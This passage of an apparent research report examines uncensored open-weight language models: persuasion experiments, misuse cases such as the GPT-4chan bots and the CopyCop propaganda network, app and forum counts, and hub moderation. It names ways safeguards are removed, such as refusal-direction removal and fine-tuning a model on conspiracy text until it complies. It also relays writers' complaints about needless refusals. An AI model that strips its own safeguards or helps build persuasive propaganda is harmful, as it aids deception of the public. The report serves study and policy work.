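| The prompt asks for facts and evidence, not just for persuasion | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power for pretraining | 1.59 |
| The model gets information about the person | 0.43 |
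| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (the same two Llama models) | 0.26, not statistically significant |

Differences in the developer's general training could matter more than any of these. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The result for the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion weights and can run on a laptop, attracted the most concern. Picking the best replies raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on closed models.

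This result is less alarming for shared adapters because the gain came from the second model rather than from changes to the small model's weights. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. It chose among the small model's replies at every turn. An adapter file can carry only the effect of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning the small model made no measurable difference here.

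If support for a policy averaged 50 points in the control group, it would average about 56 among people who had talked to the ordinary small model, and about 59 among those who had talked to the same model with the best replies selected. An average gain of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9, or that half the people moved by 18 and the rest not at all. Either way, many people who started at 30 would still oppose the policy afterwards.

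Part of the change also fades. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants had kept 36% to 42% of the original effect. If the small model's effect faded at the same rate, 3 to 4 of its 9 points would remain after a month.

Most propaganda consists of posts and articles, which seem to persuade less than conversations do. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, so the message's effect was about 7 points.

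Persuasion on ordinary political issues doesn't seem to require an uncensored model. Closed models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, with their developers' safety training intact, produced arguments for the positions they were given. Removing refusals would presumably matter more for arguing for extremist causes, which these experiments did not cover.

### A smaller experiment with an uncensored model

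Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, came to a different conclusion about fine-tuning. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state and whether to keep the penny, and measured their opinions before and after each text. Some of the texts came from a shared Llama model with 8 billion weights, from which someone else had already removed the refusal direction. The model still refused an instruction to write more persuasively, so the researchers fine-tuned it on text from conspiracy websites, and it then complied. One group of participants read texts by this version, and another read texts by a version trained further on persuasive arguments.

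Opinions moved by an average of 0.103 on the study's scale in the first group and 0.178 in the second, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the reader of the persuasion-trained texts would have moved further about 58% of the time. The difference was largest among people who had agreed least with the positions beforehand, and it almost disappeared among those who had agreed most and had less room to move. A final round of training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing.

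The finding on fine-tuning by Dalmiere and colleagues deserves less weight than the one by Hackenburg and colleagues. Dalmiere and colleagues tested 339 readers and did not register their plan in advance, while 27,605 people took part in the experiment that tested fine-tuning on persuasive conversations. In the smaller study, texts that GPT-4 was prompted to make persuasive had no more effect than neutral ones (0.055 against 0.056), although other studies have found such texts effective. The texts or the participants may have been unusual.

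The comparison may also overstate the effect of persuasion training. A model trained only on conspiracy websites may argue badly, and training it on well-made arguments could partly repair the damage. This can't be the whole explanation, because the persuasion-trained model's texts also moved readers much further than GPT-4's did. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training, because every trained version went through the conspiracy training first.

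Other researchers have compared AI with human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which chatbots had an average effect of 0.203 on the study's scale and videos of human advocates had an average effect of 0.135. The videos lasted no more than a minute, so the humans had much less time to make their case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) removes part of this handicap by comparing the two in the same medium, and AI was still more persuasive. These results are for AI in general and don't show that altering a model's weights makes it more persuasive.

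### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the changes that increased the number of claims tended to lower their accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

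The two Llama models lost much less accuracy. Picking the most persuasive replies lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.9 points, although it didn't make the models more persuasive.

The researchers also estimated that combining everything that increased persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. The combined system would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. The average condition made 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. A person talking to the combined system would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims, while the average participant heard about one.

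False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Making many claims seems to help whether or not they are true, and a model that makes many in a short time gets more of them wrong. If so, a propagandist would have little reason either to train a model to lie or to correct its mistakes.

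### Paid attention and real exposure

The participants in these experiments gave the models far more attention than most political messages get. Dalmiere and colleagues told participants to read each text carefully for at least 45 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants the full fee after two turns of conversation, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. However, they had already signed up for a paid study, and the survey had presented them with the chatbot and the topic.

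Outside a study, a person has to come across the chatbot, want to discuss politics with it and keep going for several minutes. If one in a hundred people who see a link to a persuasive chatbot have such a conversation, and it moves them by 9 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the link is 0.09 points. The people who start talking may also be those who already agree and so have the least room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues consider attention perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. They cite preliminary evidence that long conversations full of facts, which worked best in their experiments, may be among the hardest to bring about in real life.

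A propagandist can avoid part of this problem by publishing articles and posts, which reach people who never chose to talk to a chatbot. But readers may give these only a few seconds, and will often see opposing messages on the same day. The effect of about 7 points for a written message was measured in people the researchers had paid to read it, so it is probably closer to an upper limit than to the effect of an ordinary post.

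## Documented uses in propaganda, extremism, crime and ordinary work

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they ask it. Most of what researchers know about the use of altered models therefore comes from operators who boasted or made mistakes, from posts on forums, and from the code of published applications. The cases below fall into four grades of evidence:

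- observed use: outsiders have seen an identified model at work;
- likely use: several clues point to an altered model, but nobody has confirmed it;
- stated intention: somebody has announced, recommended or claimed a use, with no evidence that it took place;
- availability: a model or application exists, and nobody has documented its use.

### GPT-4chan

The clearest case of observed political use, and one of the oldest, is GPT-4chan, which the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made by fine-tuning the open-weight model GPT-J. He released a video about it in June 2022. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, the training data came from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the message site 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common. The posts dated from 2016 to 2019, and Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022)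 gives the total as 3.3 million threads.

Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, told Vice that Kilcher had to use GPT-J because OpenAI's GPT-3 had safeguards against building such a bot. He did not have to remove any refusals, so GPT-4chan is not an uncensored model in the strict sense.

Kilcher then had nine copies of the model post anonymously on /pol/. In 24 hours they wrote about 15,000 messages, which Kilcher estimated was more than 10% of all posts on the board that day. Over several days the total passed 30,000. Other users were confused at first, but the bots posted so often and in so many threads that people soon worked out what they were.

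Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, with a card warning that it would very likely produce offensive text. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let it write 30,000 unfiltered messages. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that the bot experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate" but that the company had decided to keep the model. Its reasons were that the card and video gave clear warnings, that it had switched off the feature for trying the model on the page, and that researchers might learn something from a model trained on such data.

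Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before releasing GPT-4chan, but the company's gating feature was not yet ready. Several people in the discussion objected that anyone could still download the model while the feature was being built. Hugging Face rushed the feature out, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards blocked all downloads. By then the model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times, and several people had put copies on other sites. Hugging Face has since developed its policy on such models considerably.

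Kilcher called the GPT-4chan project a prank and asked critics for a concrete example of harm that the model had caused and that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. He argued that users of /pol/ expect bots and abuse, and that the model was too hard to steer for a targeted hate campaign. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, answered that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent, which no ethics board would have allowed. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, thought the harm was so foreseeable that it made no sense to wait for an example. Later that month, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment.

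Kilcher's question is reasonable when applied to the uploaded file, since GPT-J was already public and anyone with the skill could have trained it on the same posts. It is a weaker defence of the bots, which had already posted. Neither side had measured anything. Cramer tried the demo four times, got offensive text three times, and guessed that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few for such an estimate, which would also cover only what the bots wrote, not how it affected readers.

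Kilcher recorded the bots' exchanges with 4chan users and offered the data to researchers, which may provide better evidence. Researchers could use it to check whether the bots drew more hostile replies than human posters did, or whether threads changed after the bots joined. According to The Gradient, the project early on aimed to produce a paper on a kind of Turing test, but Kilcher abandoned that aim.

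Kilcher also claimed as a scientific result that GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient points out that all three models did worse than random guessing. Training on 4chan may have raised the score just by making GPT-4chan's choices more random.

Other chatbots appeared on 4chan the following year. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2023) found some that wrote scenes of extreme violence and neo-Nazi sexual assault. The models behind these chatbots are unidentified, so they could be uncensored models or ordinary ones with a jailbreak.

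### CopyCop

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 new sites that year, including 94 aimed at Germany's elections. The company, which sells intelligence about online threats, thinks John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, very likely runs them. It believes he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

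The network publishes its invented stories, often backed by deepfake videos or forged documents, among a much larger number of news articles rewritten by a language model. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 just republished news. The network seems to use the language model mainly to fill the sites with enough material, often with a pro-Russian slant, to make them look like real newspapers.

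Part of the evidence that this model is uncensored comes from Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and said people needed to train them "from the Russian perspective". He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune Western models on them, and he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. In a French television interview that June, Dougan said he didn't rely on commercial AI services, and the footage showed a script that called software for running models locally. Recorded Future also found that a domain linked to Dougan hosted a login page for a program used to chat with self-hosted models.

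The rest comes from text that the operators failed to delete. One article from February 2025 included the model's message to its operator, offering a rewrite based on knowledge up to January 2023. Recorded Future took this date and Dougan's description as evidence that the model was an uncensored Llama with 8 billion weights. That Llama's official knowledge cutoff is March 2023, so the match is only approximate, and models often produce the wrong date when describing their own cutoff.

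Recorded Future considers it very likely that CopyCop runs its own uncensored models, and likely that they are versions of Llama 3, though it sometimes gives the base model as Llama 3.1, which is a different model. It also names two uploads, chosen because they were the most popular, and describes them as "likely" in use in one place and "potentially" in use in another. Training on TASS articles is only a stated plan, and nobody has shown that TASS agreed to it or that Dougan carried it out.

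Other leftovers included a note, at the end of a supposed exclusive about Russian attack plans, that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. Another article included the model's request for its operator to clarify a muddled instruction. Recorded Future suggests that removing refusals may have made the model worse at following instructions. This is possible, since fine-tuning has damaged models' open-ended answers in experiments. But small models with their safety training intact make such mistakes too, and anyone who read the articles before publishing them would have caught these, so the leftovers are better evidence that nobody checked the articles than that the model was uncensored.

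There is more evidence for the funding. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Belton, 2024), a Washington Post article, reports on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. According to the Sun Journal's reprint, a GRU officer had been paying Dougan since April 2022. Some payments came after Dougan's sites began having trouble using Western AI systems in spring 2024. He asked for money to build a server that would generate its own AI content, and the server was running by that summer. Dougan denied any connection with the GRU, said nobody sent him money, and said the documents must be fabrications.

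The U.S. Treasury Department's press release of 31 December 2024, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, gives a similar account but does not mention Dougan. It says the GRU paid to build and maintain the Moscow institute's AI server and to run at least 100 websites, and contributed to the rent of the apartment that housed the server. The Treasury and the Post may have relied on some of the same intelligence, so their accounts may not be independent.

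Neither of them names a model. Recorded Future says its evidence corroborates the Post's findings about an uncensored Llama 3, but the republished article doesn't mention Llama. The model was identified through Recorded Future's own analysis.

It is unclear how much removing refusals helped CopyCop. By mid-2023 Dougan was already using AI to translate Russian news into English and give it a tone critical of NATO. The network's first viral story, a false claim that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1.1 million at Cartier, came out that October, months before the new server. The server's main advantage was that no Western company could cut Dougan off. He could have had the same advantage with any open-weight model that didn't refuse too many of his requests.

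### Neo-Nazi and jihadist groups

There is less evidence of use by violent extremists. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* reports that Rinaldo Nazzaro recommended a model to followers who might "need info from totally uncensored AI". Canada lists The Base as a terrorist organisation, and the FBI has arrested several of its members. Nazzaro had small followings on the sites where he posted, and few people responded. 404 Media had seen no evidence of whether his followers used the model or what they generated with it.

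Nazzaro may not have recommended an uncensored model in the strict sense. He told his followers that it was not a chatbot and couldn't hold a conversation, which sounds like a model that has only been pretrained. 404 Media also reports that an earlier model from the same company had given instructions for killing people and for ethnic cleansing. This fits the outlet's earlier article, *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, about Mistral's first release, Mistral-7B-v0.1. If Nazzaro meant that model or a similar one, he was recommending a developer's official release, and taking down every altered model on Hugging Face would have made no difference.

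He had also used ChatGPT, and the Daily Dot reports that he shared screenshots of its answers to questions about attacking infrastructure. An uncensored model would therefore have added something only where ChatGPT refused or answered badly, and none of these articles compares the two models' answers.

Some extremists want models of their own because they think mainstream ones are biased. GNET (2024) found widespread suspicion of AI on the far right and quoted Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, complaining that every language model he had worked with had a liberal slant. FuehrerLLM, an attempt to build a dedicated Nazi model, may reflect the same demand.

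Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) summarises a LinkedIn post about the project by Sarah Womer, an analyst who studies how violent groups use the internet. Womer found an early-stage plan to combine a language model with a game and cryptocurrency funding, and to recruit in the United States, Germany and Argentina. An account on X claims to be run by the project's AI. The summary gives no base model, training data or number of users, and no sign of a release. The journal calls the project a recruitment-to-radicalisation pipeline, which is premature because this is another stated intention and the project may not have recruited anyone.

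The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025) reports that MEMRI, which monitors extremist media, found several chatbots that imitate Hitler and promote his genocidal ideology. They could be fine-tunes or ordinary models instructed to play him.

Lin and colleagues examined one such application on GitHub and found that it used an adapter trained on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The base model had only 410 million weights, about a twentieth of the most common size for uncensored models. The researchers gave the application 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, and it answered nearly all of them, while two ordinary models refused more than 90%. This is a rare documented example of a political adapter outside research. It shows that the application was available, but Lin and colleagues don't report whether anyone besides its maker used it.

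There are also scattered claims on forums. NPR, citing the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. The claim may be true, but people in such places have reasons to boast, and it doesn't identify the model.

### R1 1776

Some political fine-tunes are not extremist, such as R1 1776, which the AI search company Perplexity released in early 2025. It is a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity trained further to remove state censorship. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the original answered questions on censored subjects with approved Communist Party messages. eWeek quotes Perplexity as saying that it could not use the model's reasoning ability without first dealing with this bias. The company also put the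 altered model on its own paid platform, so this is an observed deployment.

Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and other models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the retraining let the model discuss more subjects without reducing its overall performance.

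A test for evasion can't establish Perplexity's claim that the new model's answers are unbiased. A model could answer every question about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square directly and still lean towards an American point of view. The model's name refers to the year of the Declaration of Independence, which suggests that the company had American politics in mind. Checking for a slant would require comparing the answers with those of models from several countries, or having people with different politics rate them. It is also unclear whether the retraining weakened the model's refusals on subjects such as weapons.

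R1 1776 is evidence against treating all removal of refusals as misuse. Trainers can use much the same technique to make a model discuss a massacre that a government denies or to make it praise a massacre.

### Crime and commercial services

Lin and colleagues labelled 11,598 models as uncensored and sorted them by the functions their uploaders declared. A model could have more than one function.

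| Declared function | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Erotic or other adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Sex and fiction are far more common in this list than hacking, and only about 2% of the models are advertised for hate speech. The labels are evidence of what uploaders think people want, but they don't show what people did with the models, since a user can ask a role-play model to write a phishing message.

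Lin and colleagues used settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify 52 web applications that ran on models they had classed as uncensored. Thirty-seven offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking or malicious code, and 8 adult storytelling, and some offered more than one of these. About 71% of the applications charged by subscription or credits, so there is demand from paying users. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that it hosted prompts for role-play about child sexual abuse. Its operators banned such prompts and had begun removing them, but users found ways around the rules.

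10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that deliberately exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous because their functions could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. By function, 37% were general chatbots, 16% cybersecurity tools and 16% document-processing programs.

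As in its count of uploads, 10a Labs had an AI model sort the applications and did not check the labels against human judgement. The malicious category is broad enough to include some applications that harm nobody. The "ambiguous" label could describe most general-purpose software, so it does not imply partial guilt. 10a Labs argues that leaving out safeguards is still a deliberate choice, but some developers may have picked a convenient default. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, largely because it is easy to install from a popular registry.

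Lin and colleagues had earlier reached a very different result. Two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They considered most of them benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, including the Hitler imitation, and none was for hacking.

The gap between 6% and 25% could reflect a real change, because 10a Labs collected its data later and found that new applications had risen from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. It could equally come from wider searches, a different definition, or an AI classifier that labels software malicious more readily than two people reading the code. Without a sample labelled by both methods, neither percentage is a good estimate of how much of this software is used for crime.

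Published code is only evidence that an application is available. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, and a few popular projects account for much of that total. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. In one case from 10a Labs, one user had published two hacking applications, with 201 and 25 stars. Their malicious features came from instructions and connected software, and the user had not altered the shared model further.

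Criminal forums provide more direct but limited evidence. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, some advertised as running on GPT-J, the model Kilcher had used. In most of the others, experienced users explained how to build a free alternative to the criminal services on sale. In a similar exchange, which NPR reported from research by Alice, one person wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing refusals.

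The 32 listings are 0.2% of the total, which suggests that uncensored models were a minor topic on these forums. However, criminals may discuss them in private channels or without using the model names that the search relied on. The listings are offers and advice, so they are stronger evidence of intention than of completed crimes.

### The missing evidence on effects

None of these cases comes with a measured effect on an audience or a victim. For CopyCop, the closest measure is a count of views. A researcher at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Belton that the network's posts, articles and videos had reached 37.7 million views by May 2024 and 64 million by October. This 70% rise followed the installation of the new server, but the period also included most of a presidential campaign, and some of the most viral items were fake videos and recordings, which a text model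 like Llama can't produce. A view may also last only a second or come from a bot, and view counts don't measure whether anyone believed the story.

Researchers could compare how many articles CopyCop published, how often readers shared them and how quickly its sites disappeared before and after the network changed models. To estimate the effect on opinion, they could randomly assign some people to read real CopyCop articles.

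Evidence connecting these models to victims of crime is missing. Victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used, but police could find out by examining a suspect's computer. A count of seized computers containing such models would be more useful than another count of uploads, though establishing whether a model had helped with the crime would still require interviews or logs.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. Kilcher made a video about his bots, and CopyCop left its model's messages in published articles. An operation that removed such messages would probably have escaped notice, so there may be many more like CopyCop. Journalists and analysts have good reason to report a neo-Nazi's talk of using AI even if nobody acts on it, so stated intentions may get more attention than they deserve.

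### The case for uncensored models

Security testing is one of the least controversial reasons that people give for making and using uncensored models. Someone hired to test a company's defences may need a convincing phishing message or a working attack, which an ordinary model may refuse to write. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching bad actors. Sam Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher at NCITE, said that the police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Neither man campaigns for uncensored AI, and Schwartz's company sells protection against it.

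Researchers have also used language models to generate hate speech, because training a filter to detect it takes many examples. The Gradient lists four earlier projects that trained or used models for this purpose. None of them released a model trained to produce hate speech, so they are a precedent for the research but not for sharing the weights.

Writers complain about needless refusals. A novelist may want a murderer's point of view or an explicit love scene, and a model that can't distinguish fiction from a real plan will be of little use. Such refusals also annoy some critics of uncensored models. Cramer, who accused Kilcher of inventing a "hate speech machine", said she found GPT-3's safeguards deeply annoying and that they distorted her results.

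Privacy is another common reason. A model on a person's own computer can run without the internet, so a doctor can use it on patients' records, and a user can ask about an illness or a sexual problem without a company keeping the conversation. Any open-weight model run this way is just as private, so privacy is a reason to remove refusals only when the ordinary model won't discuss the subject.

The broadest argument is about who should decide what is acceptable. The developer of a popular refusal-removal tool told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides this, which creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent. On this view, what people ask a private machine is their own business, and the law should deal with those who go on to hurt others. R1 1776 supports this argument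 somewhat, because the refusals Perplexity removed served a government's interests rather than the user's safety.

A developer might reply that refusing to help make a bomb is not censorship in the same sense, and most people would probably agree. But one edit can remove both kinds of refusal, so a person who only wants frank answers about history or sex often ends up with a model that will also discuss explosives.

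### Altering a model and downloading one

Most of the uses above require an uncensored model, but it doesn't have to be public. A security company can alter a model for its own staff, and a laboratory can do the same for an experiment. Uploading the result mainly helps people who couldn't have made it themselves. The Gradient makes this argument against Kilcher, who kept the code for his bots private and argued that he had not made hate campaigns easier. But he had publicly released a trained model and the code to run it on a server, and both would be useful to someone who can program but knows little about AI.

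The difference has shrunk as removing safeguards has become easier. Schwartz told NPR that a $400 laptop is now enough to do it. For small models, a ban on sharing would delay a determined person by a few minutes. It would matter more for the largest models, which need expensive hardware to alter, and for people who would never install anything. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 110 mention a connection to Telegram, a messaging service, where using an uncensored model takes no more skill than sending a text. For unskilled users, easy access could matter most in harassment, scams and propaganda, which require less expertise than hacking or laboratory work.

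One compromise would be to share uncensored models only with people who explain what they want them for. Kilcher did this with his records of the bots' conversations, which researchers had to request from him. Oakden-Rayner proposed a similar system for the model itself, based on the registration required of medical researchers who use patients' data. This would serve security testers and academics fairly well, but it would do little for a novelist or someone with an embarrassing medical question, who would have to justify themselves to a stranger. A company or committee would also have to decide which purposes are good enough, and many people who defend uncensored models object to that.

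## What hub moderation has achieved

The company that runs a public hub decides whether an altered model uploaded there stays up. Hugging Face has removed some models, often after users or journalists complained, but thousands of uncensored language models remain on the site. Image models provide better evidence about strict rules. In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, then deleted at least 50,000 of them. Its users copied more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

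### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives such documents, had recorded no change on its *Hugging Face Content Policy* page by its last capture on 21 October 2026. The policy bans sexual material involving minors, anything that breaks the law, intentionally deceptive content such as disinformation and phishing, and sexual content used for harassment or "created without explicit consent". According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, the list includes private information about other people and infringements of intellectual property. Another rule covers content designed to disrupt computer systems, enter them without permission or generate malicious code. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face explains that it built the policy around consent,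 both to what users see and to how others represent them.

None of these rules is about refusals. Most depend on a model's intended use, and a person who removes a model's refusals may have had no particular use in mind. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe uploading an uncensored model as a violation of the policy. Stokel-Walker reads the policy more narrowly and points out that a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for attacks. The narrower reading fits the wording better. It also fits the company's conduct, since it has left thousands of models with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names on public view.

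One clause goes further by requiring users to take "appropriate steps", before uploading anything, to minimise the risk that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The clause concerns what a model could be used for, whatever its maker intended, so someone who removes a model's refusals and does nothing else would seem to breach it. ConductAtlas describes the duty as applying to all users in its summary but elsewhere labels it a rule for Australian users, so it may have little force in other countries.

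Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside the listed categories as machine learning advances. ConductAtlas notes that this clause provides no criteria, process or notice. The company could therefore start removing uncensored models without rewriting its policy, and their makers would have little basis for an appeal. The rules above don't ban a political slant either, though a fine-tune that argues for a political party would break them if its maker built it to spread disinformation or run fake accounts.

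Nvidia may soon be responsible for moderation on Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that the chip-maker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and promised that it would remain open to models from every developer. The purchase is not yet complete, although some reports describe it as complete. Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The US Justice Department is investigating whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a main distribution point for AI. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reported on 1 December that this inquiry was continuing and that European regulators were also examining the deal. These inquiries are about competition, so their outcome may not affect which models the site hosts.

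### Content or tool

A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks a rule. A model is harder to judge because it is partly content and partly a tool, and the same file can produce a poem for one user and a phishing message for another. An adapter trained to draw one actress naked is close to being content because it has hardly any other use, while an uncensored language model is much closer to being a tool.

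A hub could judge models by the purpose the uploader declares, which is easy to check but also easy to change. Judging them by ability would be harder to evade, but a ban on models that can write harmful text would also cover official releases that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. How people use a model matters most, but the hub can't see that once they have downloaded it. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. These criteria are sensible, but they leave a lot to the judgement of whoever handles a complaint.

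Hubs have promoted licences that forbid certain uses, restricted access to some files (as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan), automated some of their checks and drafted policies in public.

### The audience warning

Lin and colleagues found that 1,916 (16.5%) of the 11,598 models they classed as uncensored carried the label "Not For All Audiences". They treat the label as Hugging Face's finding that a model violates its content policy, which would make 16.5% a sort of enforcement rate.

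This seems to be a misreading, because the label is a tag on the model's card, which the uploader writes. According to Hugging Face's newsletter, the tag is meant to spare people violent and sexual content they did not ask for. The company's staff may sometimes add or request the tag, but the figure mostly measures how often uploaders label their own work.

Uploaders do not label their work very reliably either. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models declared as intended for erotic or other adult role-play, which should carry the warning tag. Even if all 1,916 warning tags were on those models, 44% of the models would have none.

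Calculating an enforcement rate would require a list of uncensored models from some past date and a check on how many have since disappeared, with deletions by their owners counted separately. Three research groups already have such lists. Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face doesn't act against uncensored models before publication and intervenes only when users report them. If so, the rate would depend partly on how many users report these models rather than ignore them.

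### Removals of language and voice models

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3, with its refusals removed, to anyone who accepted certain conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also had an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model whose developer had filtered hacking material out of its training data.

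The pattern of what was removed and what stayed up looks more like the result of a complaint about one page than of a consistent rule, though this is a guess, because Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about it. A ban based on declared purpose could explain why more discreetly named models survived, but it should also have removed another account's version of GLM-5.3, which was still up and described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claimed that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. If the ban were based on ability, all of the models should have been removed.

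Experts disagree about what the company should do. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from offering the results to everyone. Andrew Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction enabled the cheapest method of removing them, said he felt "a bit torn".

Enforcement has also been uneven in politics. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that in late 2023 the company removed several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice. Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale had pointed to two of these removals in a paper on how AI hubs moderate models. In one case, a co-founder of Hugging Face explained that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of software the model relied on, and that impersonating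 somebody without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. Both reasons seem to apply equally to models of Joe Biden singing, but 404 Media found these still available.

China had blocked Hugging Face shortly before, and the article raises the question of whether the company was protecting Xi. The evidence can't settle this, because moderators who act only on complaints would produce the same result without favouritism if somebody had complained about Xi and nobody about Biden. Researchers could test for bias by reporting matched pairs of models, identical except for the politician, and comparing how the company responds. The cause may matter little to users, because either way some political models will stay up while others just like them are taken down.

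### Civitai before the ban

Civitai's ban is the closest thing to a natural experiment on removing altered models. It had a clear date and covered a whole category, and researchers kept a list of the deleted files. Most of the models were adapters, which are small enough for volunteers to copy in large numbers.

In a count from just before the ban, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025, *Deepfakes on Demand*) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people, the great majority of them on Civitai. On that site, they collected every model tagged "Celebrity", after checking that such models nearly always aimed at realistic pictures of a real person. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. Of the roughly 2,000 models they examined more closely, 96% targeted women. The targets included global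 celebrities and Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

The tag will have missed models whose uploaders did not apply it. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. They inferred sexual purposes from the models' names, descriptions and tags such as "porn", so they could not tell how many of the models were used for pornography.

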